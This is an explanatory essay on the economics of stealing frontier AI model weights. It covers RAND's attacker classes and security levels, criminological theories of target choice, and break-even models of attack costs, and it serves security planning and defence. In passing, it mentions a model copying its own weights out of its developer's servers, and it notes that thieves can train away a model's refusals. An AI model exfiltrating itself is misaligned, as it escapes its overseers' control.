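# Attacker economics and the theft of AI model weights: who would steal from whom, and how much security that calls for

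## What model weights are and who might steal them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training, and they contain everything the model has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, uses its weights in a long series of calculations that turn a prompt into an answer. The weights are stored as files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. Weight theft means copying the weights without authorization, whether the thief is an outsider who breaks in or an employee who already has access. Attacker economics is the study of what a thief would gain from the weights, what the attempt would cost, and why the thief would choose one developer over another.

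### Why a copy is enough

The most detailed public study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organization. It begins by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. GPT-4 also took thousands of years of processor time, spread over many chips, and, by rumor, more than ten terabytes of training data. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These models are now several generations old, but the gap between the two costs matters to a thief because someone who steals a model pays only to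 run it.

A thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the developer gave it before training began. Running the model costs little per word, but a model whose weights fill terabytes will not fit on a hobbyist's machine, so the thief has to own or rent servers. Nevo and colleagues think the architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many engineers need to know, and one of them could memorize it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said the thief would also need some skill in machine learning, but called all these needs "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights from scratch.

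The thief also escapes the developer's controls. Customers normally use a model through an interface that lets the developer watch for abuse, but the developer can't monitor a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who has the weights can remove those refusals with further training. However, the weight files are so large that copying them out takes time and bandwidth, which gives a watchful security team a chance to notice the theft.

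### What counts as theft

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, which gives the new model some of the other's abilities without copying its weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By Anthropic's account, the laboratories obtained Claude's answers and still had to train their own models.

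Nevo and colleagues use a broader scope, "theft, copying, or mimicry," and count distillation among the ways to attack a model. A narrower sense that excludes distillation works better for the question of who steals from whom, because distillation requires little more than customer accounts, while weight theft requires a break-in or an insider.

Thieves may also want the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the two kinds of theft. Stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability." A stolen training technique is useless until someone with computing power, data and engineers applies it, but it can then improve every later model. An attacker who wants to use a frontier model (one at or beyond the best of its day) would steal the weights, while one who wants to build such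 models might well prefer the technique.

A leak begins with someone the developer allowed to hold the weights. Meta's Llama in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024 both became public through authorized recipients, and neither company had guarded its model closely. Other developers deliberately release open-weight models for anyone to download, and Nevo and colleagues point out that there is then no value in guarding any particular copy. China has embraced this practice, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A good free model weakens the case for stealing a similar one. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's servers as a distinct form of insider threat.

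### Who might try

Amateurs are the lowest tier of attackers. They include hobbyists, teenagers with downloaded scripts, and more experienced hackers who try the same attack on thousands of websites to see which one is vulnerable. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that these attackers usually want money, or else amusement. Many of them would attack an AI developer only by accident.

Criminal groups are more patient. They steal intellectual property or install ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The more skilled groups have zero-days, which are software flaws the makers don't yet know about, and can stay inside a network for a long time.

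An insider who is a poor hacker can still be more dangerous than a skilled outsider, because the insider is already past the first line of defense. In Nevo's thought experiment, the head of an AI company has 50 employees who can read the weights, and is 98 percent sure that each one will stay honest. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is invented, and real employees influence and watch one another, so the result isn't a forecast, but it shows how fast small doubts add up as more people get access. The danger also depends on who is backing the insider, since a criminal group or a state can bribe or blackmail an employee who would never have acted alone.

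Competitors are harder to classify. A rival developer already has the servers and engineers to use stolen weights, and Anthropic's accusation suggests that some rivals will break another company's terms of service on a large scale. Breaking into its network would be a much more serious step. RAND doesn't put competitors in a separate class, and the nearest entry in its scheme is "industrial espionage organizations," which it groups with crime syndicates.

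States have more ways to steal weights than any other attacker. They can combine hacking with recruited spies and physical break-ins, they can tap communication networks, and their operatives don't have to fear their own police. Nevo compares the routine work of state hacking groups, such as stealing commercial secrets, to a country's army, and the few operations a government cares about most to its special forces.

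### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Nevo and colleagues reduce this variety to a scale of five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each class has an upper limit on the resources an operation can use and a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | SL1: can likely stop them |
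| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely stop most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access | SL3: can likely stop them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4: can likely stop most |
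| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

The figures are rough, and the classes mark points along a continuum. Insiders and crime syndicates are both in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though they have little else in common.

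The table classifies operations rather than the organizations that run them. Even a skilled gang is working at OC2 when its attacks are untargeted. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they keep OC5 for a handful of targets. The class a developer faces therefore depends partly on how much the attacker wants that developer's weights. The same intelligence agency could assign 100 people or 1,000 to the theft, or have no interest in it.

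The security levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and prompt software updates. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, not on laptops. SL3 adds a program against insider threats, tight limits on who can access the weights, and two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four independent security layers and hardware that caps how much data can leave the weight store. SL5 requires eight layers and a network completely cut off from the outside world, except where the model has to serve customers.

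In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a nonprofit task force that wants to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard keeps RAND's top adversary, which has 1,000 people and $1 billion.

### How RAND built the scale

The scale rests mostly on expert judgment. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and a large body of published material, they compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories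 and range from stolen passwords and malicious code to compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. The team included a vector if they found it in a real attack, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was emerging but likely.

The team then scored how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. Social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, scores 3 for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upward. Bribery scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for every class below the states, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. The team initially assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks, then adjusted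 the result through further rounds of consultation.

These numbers estimate the chance that an attack achieves a useful step toward the weights at a hypothetical average tech company with only SL1 protection. They are not the odds of losing a frontier model, because a developer that has invested in security should do better and a complete theft usually requires several such steps. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, some without giving numbers, and Nevo and colleagues describe each score as a "center of mass" of opinion.

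Experts also agreed much more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts believed standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others believed that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thinks the evidence rules out the first view. The second looks overstated too, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. That still leaves a wide range of views on the attackers that the largest developers worry about.

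Staff and budget may also be becoming less reliable measures of an attacker's skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If software can do the work of several experienced hackers, two people with a small budget could mount what counted as an OC3 operation in 2024. The budgets are also misleading for the most capable attackers, because a state that reuses its existing tools pays far less for one more operation than it paid to build them.

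### What the scale leaves open

Nevo and colleagues include the attacker's willingness to act in their scores, but only for an attacker who has already decided to steal model weights. They also note that many attempts are more likely to produce a success than one. If attackers launch n independent operations against a developer, and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 30 percent, five attempts produce at least one success 83 percent of the time. With no attempts the risk is zero, however weak the defenses. RAND's scale helps a developer think about p, but to estimate n, the developer has to know who wants its weights and what else those people could be doing with their time.

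RAND deliberately did not specify how much security a developer needs. Nevo and colleagues write that the security levels do not "imply what security outcomes are required." A developer choosing a level should consider what its model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security, and whether comparable abilities are available elsewhere, but the study has no rule for choosing a level from these factors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would take to protect a given secret from a given adversary if an organization wants to do so, and they leave judgments about specific adversaries to others.

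RAND's scale sets out what it takes to stop each class of attacker, but not which class a given developer will face. That is a sensible way to write a security framework, but a developer deciding between SL2 and SL4 also needs to know which attackers to expect. If it guesses too low, it spends money on defenses that its actual attackers can get past. If it guesses too high, it slows its own research, because the upper levels restrict how researchers work. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside AI, from research on burglars, extortionists and spies.

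## How criminologists explain the choice of a target

Criminologists have long studied why offenders pick one target over another. Most of their evidence comes from burglary, car theft and shoplifting, where police records and victim surveys cover very many cases. Far too few thefts of model weights are known for that kind of study, so anyone who wants to predict them has to take a theory developed for other crimes and check which parts apply.

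### Routine activity theory

In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson asked why reported burglary in the United States roughly tripled between 1960 and 1975, even though poverty and unemployment fell during the 1960s and people stayed in school longer. Those changes should have reduced burglary if hardship caused crime.

In routine activity theory, a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, in the same place at the same time. A guardian may be a police officer, but is more often a neighbor or a relative who happens to be around. Later criminologists also count objects such as fences and cameras as guardians. If any of these conditions isn't met, the crime doesn't happen, and crime can rise even when the number of would-be criminals doesn't.

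Cohen and Felson thought this had happened to American homes. More married women had taken jobs and more people lived alone, so more houses stood empty during the day. The share of households with nobody home at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. The things inside were also getting easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalog weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. If they were right, burglars should have shifted toward houses in the daytime. Daytime burglaries of homes did rise from 16 percent of all burglaries in 1960 to 33 percent in 1975, while burglaries of businesses fell from 60 percent to 36 percent.

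Cohen and Felson also built a yearly measure of how many American households were likely to be empty or thinly occupied, and found that it tracked the rates of five serious crimes from 1947 to 1974. That is weaker evidence, because two series that both rise for decades will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The shift toward daytime burglary is stronger evidence, because a general decline in morals or policing would not obviously increase burglary more by day than by night.

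Collier and Hutchings, in *Cybercrime*, report that criminologists apply this theory to online crime more often than any other. It is useful for studying weight theft because it draws attention to ordinary business changes. If a developer doubles its research staff or starts running its model in another company's data centers, its weights may become easier to steal even if no more people want to steal them.

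### Offenders who weigh their options

Routine activity theory takes the offender's motivation for granted. That is tolerable for burglary, because burglars want much the same things, but it leaves out a lot when the possible thieves range from bored teenagers to intelligence agencies.

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke, two criminologists who had worked at Britain's Home Office, developed the rational choice perspective in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986). They assume that offenders commit crimes to get something, whether money, status or excitement, and weigh the likely reward against the effort and the risk. The weighing can be crude. A burglar deciding between two houses has a few minutes and little information, and may rely on rules of thumb such as avoiding any house with a car in the drive. Offenders respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one.

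Cornish and Clarke also separate the decision to take up crime from the decision to commit a particular crime against a particular target. Someone might drift into burglary because of debts or friends, and then choose houses for quite different reasons. Cornish and Clarke also insist on analyzing each type of crime separately, because the considerations differ so much between crimes. They would therefore find a single theory of hackers as unhelpful as a single theory of thieves.

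Critics often complain that this approach can explain anything. If a burglar passes over a rich house, the risk must have seemed too high, and if the burglar breaks in, the reward must have seemed worth it. The complaint is fair when researchers infer the offender's reasons from the choice itself. It is weaker when researchers change the risk or the reward and watch what offenders do, as a few have now done online.

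### VIVA and CRAVED

Both theories need an account of what makes a target suitable. Cohen and Felson named four properties, which criminologists now remember by the acronym VIVA:

- **Value** is what the target is worth to the offender, which can differ from its price.
- **Inertia** is whatever makes the target hard to move or overpower, such as the weight of a refrigerator or the strength of a person.
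- **Visibility** is whether offenders know the target is there.
- **Access** is how easily an offender can get to the target and away again.

A frontier model is highly visible because its developer advertises it, although the location of its weight files may not be. VIVA covers assault as well as theft, and it leaves out what happens to stolen goods afterward. In *Hot Products*, Clarke (1999) focused on theft, using the British Crime Survey, industry surveys, and government and insurance statistics to find out which goods thieves prefer. Burglars preferred jewelry, video recorders, cash, stereos and televisions, and shoplifters preferred cassettes, cigarettes, alcohol and fashionable clothes. Clarke concluded that such goods tend to be concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable, or CRAVED. Applying this list to model weights is an extrapolation, since they are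 very different from the goods he studied, and some of the six traits fit them better than others.

*Concealable* goods are ones that a thief can hide or pass off as legitimate property. Weights are very easy to conceal because an encrypted copy looks like any other large encrypted file. The theft is harder to conceal if the thief sells access to the model, because the developer might recognize its answers.

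*Removable* goods are easy to carry away. How easy model weights are to remove depends almost entirely on the route, whereas a refrigerator is hard to move by any route. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. A thief who kept to one megabyte per second to avoid attention would need 23 days. Someone inside the building with permission to attach a drive could carry the same file out in a pocket.

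*Available* covers whether the goods exist in any number and whether thieves can get at them. Frontier weights are scarce compared with car radios because few companies have them. But a company that serves millions of customers has to load its model onto many machines, each holding all or part of a copy.

Clarke found that the cars thieves take depend on whether the thief is a joyrider, plans to sell the whole car or plans to break it up for parts, so a single ranking of targets by how *valuable* they are could mislead. The value of model weights also depends on the thief, since a government with its own data centers can use a frontier model at once, while an amateur might get more from a smaller one.

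*Enjoyable* is the criterion that fits model weights worst. Clarke was thinking of alcohol, tobacco and music, which thieves often take for their own pleasure. Some hackers would enjoy the prestige of stealing a famous model, but few people would steal weights for pleasure alone. The nearest equivalent for weights is probably usefulness to the thief.

*Disposable* means easy to sell, and Clarke suspected that the amount of theft depends critically on it. A burglar can sell a television to almost anyone, but a seller of frontier weights has to find a buyer who has the servers to run them and won't go to the police. The seller also can't offer exclusive possession, since nothing prevents them from keeping a copy, and every buyer becomes a possible competitor. A thief who wants to use the model has none of these problems. If Clarke is right, fewer thieves should steal weights for resale than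 the cost of producing them suggests, and relatively more should steal them for their own use.

All six letters rest on the assumption that the thief takes something away, which, as Collier and Hutchings point out, need not be true of stolen data. A shop that has lost all its cigarettes has none left for the next thief, but a developer whose weights have been copied still has them, so it remains as attractive a target as before to everyone who lacks them. An arrest doesn't undo the loss either, because the police can seize the thief's servers without knowing how many other copies exist.

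### Whether offenders and targets still meet

A more basic objection concerns place and time. *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (Yar, 2005) examines how much of routine activity theory applies to the internet. The separate elements apply fairly well. Online offenders have motives, their targets have value, and firewalls and system administrators act as guardians. Even inertia applies to a degree, because a large file takes longer to move and needs room on the thief's machine, as the arithmetic for weights shows.

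Yar could not carry over the requirement that the elements meet in the same place at the same time. The theory predicts burglary because people and houses have locations and schedules. Burglars tend to work near places they know, and people tend to leave their houses in the morning. On the internet, any public website is about equally close to every offender in the world, and somebody is online at every hour. Without distances or daily rhythms, the theory loses much of its predictive power.

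The American criminologist Bradford Reyns and colleagues replied that a network can take the place of a shared location, and that the two parties don't need to be present at the same moment. A fraudulent email, for example, sits in the inbox until the victim opens it. In *Environmental criminology and cybercrime* (2020), Miró-Llinares and Moneva go further and describe "cyber places," digital environments such as websites and forums where people interact. They cite empirical studies to argue that cybercrime clusters in certain situations, much as street crime clusters on certain corners. They accept that many of criminology's geographical tools would need adapting.

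Daily routines still play a part in cybercrime. Collier and Hutchings report that many kinds of cybercrime increased during the COVID-19 pandemic, while property crime and violence went down. That looks like the reverse of the change Cohen and Felson described, because people were at home more and did more online. But motivation may have changed along with opportunity. Transactions on one online black market also rose at the start of the pandemic, and discussions on its forum suggested that users were bored and that their finances were changing.

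Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) later tested the theory in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, using a sample of 9,161 people to see whether value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship predicted who became a victim of six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility clearly mattered. Accessibility and people's own caution gave mixed results, while value and technical protection such as antivirus software had almost no effect. The result for value may not carry over to weight theft, because much of the crime that hits individuals is indiscriminate, such as infected emails sent to a million people. An attacker who spends months on one AI developer has chosen that target, so value should matter more there, though the survey can't show whether it does.

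For weight theft, Yar's objection applies more to some attackers than to others. A remote hacker can try any developer from anywhere, so distance doesn't help predict who will attack whom. But an insider still needs a particular job with particular permissions, and a spy who wants to plant a device still has to get into the building. The original theory applies almost unchanged to these two, and it still matters whether a colleague is in the room.

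### Victims made up of people and machines

The theory also tends to treat the victim as a single person or organization with a certain level of risk. In *The hybrid victim*, van der Wagen and Pieters (2018) argue that this misdescribes technically sophisticated crime. They examined two Dutch police investigations and interviewed one offender.

The first investigation concerned an early form of ransomware that infected at least 65,000 computers in the Netherlands. The offenders bought advertising space on websites, including those of newspapers and libraries, and put malicious code in the advertisements. The code locked the visitor's computer and displayed a fake police notice demanding a fine of 100 euros. In the second investigation, an offender exploited a flaw in advertising software to reach the visitors of at least 148 websites, and gained control of about 3 million computers. The interviewed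 offender stole virtual goods worth thousands of euros from other players of an online game. One method was to lure a player to a fake website, take over the player's computer, and watch through the webcam until the player left the room.

In the first two cases, the people who lost control of their computers were victims partly because of weaknesses in software they had never heard of. The website owners also saw themselves as victims, although their sites had spread the infection. Van der Wagen and Pieters conclude that an offender has to deceive or control a chain of people, devices and software, and that criminologists should treat the whole chain as the victim. They borrow the idea from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats people and objects the same way in its explanations.

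A reader can accept the point about chains without adopting the sociology. It applies especially to AI developers, because the security of their weights depends on cloud providers, chip makers, software libraries written by strangers and engineers who use their own phones. A company may guard its own network well and still lose its weights through a supplier. Routine activity theory can account for this if the analyst examines access and guardians at every link. This is less convenient than giving each company a single risk score, and it shows that two developers with the same supplier share some of their risk.

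The webcam thief is also relevant to the argument over Yar. The thief waited until the guardian walked away, which is the same convergence in time that Cohen and Felson described for daytime burglary.

### Tests on online attackers

Most of this research studies victims, because attackers rarely answer surveys. Web defacement is an exception. Defacers break into websites and alter the pages, often to leave a slogan or signature, and many report their attacks, reasons and methods to a public archive called Zone-H.

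*An Exploratory Analysis of the Characteristics of Ideologically Motivated Cyberattacks* used such reports on more than 2.4 million defacements of websites hosted in the United States from 2012 to 2016. The researchers compared ideological defacements with the rest using logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of an attack changes the odds that it was ideological. Ideological attackers were more likely to hit a site repeatedly and to report using a vulnerability that was not publicly known. They were also more likely to choose homepages, university addresses ending in .edu, and addresses that belonged to foreign countries. The researchers thought this resembled the way violent extremists select targets that draw attention to their cause.

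Splitting the ideological attackers into two groups changed the pattern somewhat. Attackers with political motives favored homepages and repeat attacks, while patriotic attackers favored foreign addresses. The preference for universities was no longer statistically significant in either group, so it is the least certain of the results.

These findings support the rational choice view that motive affects both which target attackers choose and how hard they try. Undisclosed vulnerabilities are scarce because each loses its value once the software's maker discovers and fixes it. Attackers apparently used more of them on targets that meant something to them. If the same holds for weight theft, a developer that matters a lot to one attacker should expect that attacker to use better tools and try more often than the developer's general reputation would suggest.

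This evidence has limits. The archive contains only successful attacks that somebody chose to report, and it has no record of the websites that attackers looked at and left alone. The regression therefore shows how ideological attacks differ from other attacks, but not why attackers choose a given site. Defacers also want an audience, whereas a thief of weights would usually prefer to go unnoticed. Holt, Leukfeldt and van de Weijer faced the same limits in *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks*, which applied the VIVA properties to 138,361 defacements of Dutch websites between 2011 and 2017. They could study only nonmonetary motives.

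Criminals and spies are closer to the attackers an AI developer worries about. *Rational choices in cyberspace* (Aybar and Guerette, 2026) uses rational choice theory and quantitative data to study how state-sponsored and non-state cyber offenders choose targets and attack them. Covering both groups is useful because a gang and a government might want the same weights for different reasons. Target properties may also be less informative about governments, since Griffith (2024), in *Application of Routine Activity Theory to Cybercrimes in the Extremist Cybercrime Database*, found that they explained little about which attacks had state sponsors.

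The cleanest evidence on how attackers weigh risk and reward comes from *Rational choice on a hacker forum*, an experiment in which researchers posted fake advertisements for stolen account credentials and varied the wording. Advertisements that warned that someone was monitoring the account drew fewer views, and ones that promised benefits drew more. During the experiment, the police happened to move against an illegal marketplace. The forum's administrators responded by removing more of the high-risk posts, then gradually eased off. Because the researchers controlled the wording, they didn't have to infer risk and reward from people's choices, which answers the complaint that rational choice theory fits any outcome. Still, clicking on an advertisement takes far less effort than a serious attempt to steal a frontier developer's weights, which could occupy a skilled team for months.

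## What an attack costs and when it pays

An economist would treat the decision to attempt a theft as a bet. The attacker pays for the attempt whether or not it works, gets the weights only if it does, and risks punishment either way.

### The attacker's calculation

Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds, V the value of the weights to this particular attacker, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance of punishment, and F the size of the penalty, with V, C and F all in money. The expected payoff is:

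pV − C − qF

The attack pays on average when this is above zero. That happens when p is higher than the break-even chance of success:

(C + qF) / V

The approach goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a criminal compares the gain from a crime with the punishment multiplied by its probability. F can include prison, sanctions or retaliation if we put a price on them. V is the hardest of the five to estimate and varies the most between attackers.

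The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an attempt costs $10 million, the ceiling for an OC4 operation, and carries a 30 percent chance of a $20 million penalty. The expected penalty is $6 million, so the attack pays only if the expected prize is more than $16 million. If the weights are worth $500 million to the attacker, the chance of success must be above 3.2 percent. If they are worth $20 million, it must be above 80 percent. If they are worth less than $16 million, the attack would not pay even if success were certain.

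An attacker who values the weights highly is therefore very hard to deter. With V at $500 million and a 20 percent chance of success, the expected gain is $100 million. Doubling the chance of punishment raises the break-even chance of success only from 3.2 to 4.4 percent, and certain punishment raises it to 6 percent. To make the attack unprofitable by raising C alone, the developer would have to increase it from $10 million to more than $94 million. Reducing p to 3 percent would be a better option, although in practice most defenses that lower p also raise C. The attacker with V at $20 million is much easier to deter, because that attacker needs an 80 percent chance of success to break even, and few attacks on a competent company have one.

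Attackers also choose how much to spend. If V is $500 million, another $1 million is worth spending when it raises the chance of success by more than 0.2 percentage points, but if V is $20 million, it has to add more than 5 points. So p depends on the developer's systems, but it also rises with how much the attacker values the weights.

A team may not attack even when the expected payoff is positive, because it could make more money doing something else. If it could expect to clear $40 million from other crimes in the same time, the theft has to beat that, and the break-even chance in the $500 million case rises to 11.2 percent. These calculations also apply only to attackers who care solely about the average payoff. A gang that could not survive losing $10 million might pass up an attack with an expected profit, and a government might accept an expected loss for reasons that have little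 to do with money.

### Trying again

If each attempt to steal a model's weights has a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and fourteen make a theft more likely than not. The developer's risk is the same whether one attacker tries ten times or ten attackers try once each.

If every attempt costs the same, repeating an attack that loses money on average only adds to the loss. With V at $20 million, for example, an attempt with a 5 percent chance of success brings in $1 million on average and costs $16 million. Repetition can make an attack profitable when later attempts cost less. Suppose the weights are worth $100 million and the attacker has no punishment to fear. The first attempt costs $10 million, because the attacker has to build tools and study the network, and each later attempt costs $1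 million. A single attempt with a 5 percent chance of success loses $5 million on average. Making up to ten such attempts and stopping at the first success gains about $23 million on average.

The risk of punishment adds up in the same way. If each attempt carries a 30 percent risk of punishment, an attacker has less than a 3 percent chance of making ten attempts unpunished. Persistence therefore suits attackers whom the police can't reach, mostly states and people under their protection.

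The 40 percent figure is also too high if the attempts resemble one another. Defenses that stop a piece of malicious code once usually stop the same code nine more times, and a failed attempt can alert the security team. Ten attempts by different methods are closer to independent, but they cost more to prepare.

### How much security stops a thief

In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) made a similar calculation for a thief with many possible victims. They considered an outsider who discovers an unreported flaw in software that many organizations use, and assumed that the thief wants money and won't attack if they expect to lose money.

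The expected profit from each theft is the value of the loot times the chance of success, minus the fine times the chance of conviction. But each theft may also reveal to defenders the software flaw it relies on, and the thefts end once the software's maker patches the flaw. If all the targets are alike, the flaw is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that one use exposes it, and a rational thief won't pay more than that to find or buy it. In an invented example, if each theft has an expected profit of $400,000 and a 10 percent chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $4 million. If defenders become twice as likely to notice it, its value falls to $2 million, even though no single theft has become harder.

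An organization can still be a target when breaking in costs more than its data are worth, because the thief can spread the cost of the flaw over every other victim who runs the same software.

Schechter and Smith also considered thieves who automate the attack and hit many targets before anyone can issue a patch. Each extra target adds loot but raises the risk of losing the whole haul. If every target holds equal loot and adds 1 percentage point to that risk, the most profitable number of targets under their equation is about 50. At 2 percentage points, it is about 25, and the expected profit is half as large. Identical defenses keep the added risk low, because a thief who has got past one can get past the rest.

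Insiders and competitors are simpler to analyze. An insider usually commits one crime against one employer, so we can compare the value of what they steal directly with the cost of the theft. A competitor wants to hurt or rob a particular company, so it doesn't need a method that works elsewhere. It can look for weaknesses specific to that company, such as a badly configured server or a careless department, and these may be the cheapest to find.

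Theft of frontier weights mostly resembles these two cases, because only a few companies have such weights and the thief can't spread the cost over thousands of victims. But AI developers run much of the same software as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in a cloud platform for other purposes can use it against an AI developer at little extra cost. The main expense may be the risk of losing the use of the flaw. If the flaw is worth $4 million in other operations, and using it against a well-monitored developer has a 25 percent chance of exposing it, that risk adds $1 million to C.

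It follows that victims who share what they learn about an attack are less attractive targets, because they reduce the thief's later income. Schechter and Smith tested none of this on real computer thefts, but they cite an older study which found that burglars were less likely to rob households with signs that they would report the crime. AI developers likewise have a reason to show that they would report a theft, though a company that has lost its weights may be reluctant to tell its rivals how it happened.

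### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that most people can't be facing a determined attacker who will try everything. Security specialists often assume such an attacker and conclude that a defender has to block everything. But the internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote, so even if two million criminals had been online, there would have been a thousand users for each. Most users ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm.

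Herley argues that an attack for money has to earn more than it costs on average, counting failed attempts. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. Many technically easy attacks are therefore not profitable.

He divides attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack costs little more when the attacker doubles the number of victims. Spam is an example, since sending a second million emails costs almost nothing. The cost of a tailored attack grows in proportion to the number of victims, because someone has to study each of them. Scalable attacks are cheap but conspicuous, and they attract defenders and competing criminals. They are also a minority of possible attacks.

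An attack that could badly hurt one person can still be unprofitable when tried on many. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Choosing the right victims is expensive too. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that the attacker needs at least one in every 20 targets to be profitable. Herley shows that the attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else, and such signs are rare. He compares this with medical tests, which after decades of research are only about 8 to 15 times more likely to flag people who have a condition than people who don't.

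Getting the money out is often the hardest part of an attack. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to move the money onward, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned only $2.7 million. Herley underestimated ransomware, which he mentioned briefly as a possibility that works best against people without good backups. It has since become a large criminal industry. His general argument still holds, because ransomware succeeded by solving the problem he had identified. The victim pays the thief directly, so the thief doesn't have to find a buyer.

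Statistical evidence supports the idea that attackers avoid unnecessary work. Developing an exploit, a working method of attacking a particular flaw, has a large fixed cost. Allodi, Massacci and Williams therefore predict in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. The finding concerns mass attackers, though, and an attacker who has already chosen one victim has less reason to wait for an easy flaw.

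These economics protect ordinary internet users and most companies much more than they protect a frontier AI developer. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that a tailored attack makes sense only when a few targets are worth a great deal and the attacker can tell which they are. Frontier developers meet both conditions, since they are few and advertise their models. A small company with a specialized model is closer to the position of an ordinary user, since an attacker would have to find it among thousands of others and then work out what its weights were good for.

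### States and the cost of one more attack

So far C has meant the whole cost of an attack. Security specialists often estimate it by pricing the attack's components. They might say, for example, that a flaw that lets an attacker run code through Chrome costs $500,000 to buy or develop. Nevo and colleagues warn in their study for RAND that this method overstates the cost for states, because a state pays only the marginal cost of using its existing tools once more.

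Some governments already invest heavily in cyber capabilities. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training, and American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year. These governments built their capabilities for many purposes and would have them even if no AI company existed, so almost none of that spending should count toward the cost of stealing a particular model.

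The effect on the break-even point is large, as these illustrative figures show:

| Attacker's position | Weights worth $20 million | Weights worth $100 million | Weights worth $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full cost of $10 million and expects a $6 million penalty | 80% | 16% | 3.2% |
| Pays the full cost of $10 million and expects no penalty | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Pays a marginal cost of $1 million and expects no penalty | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

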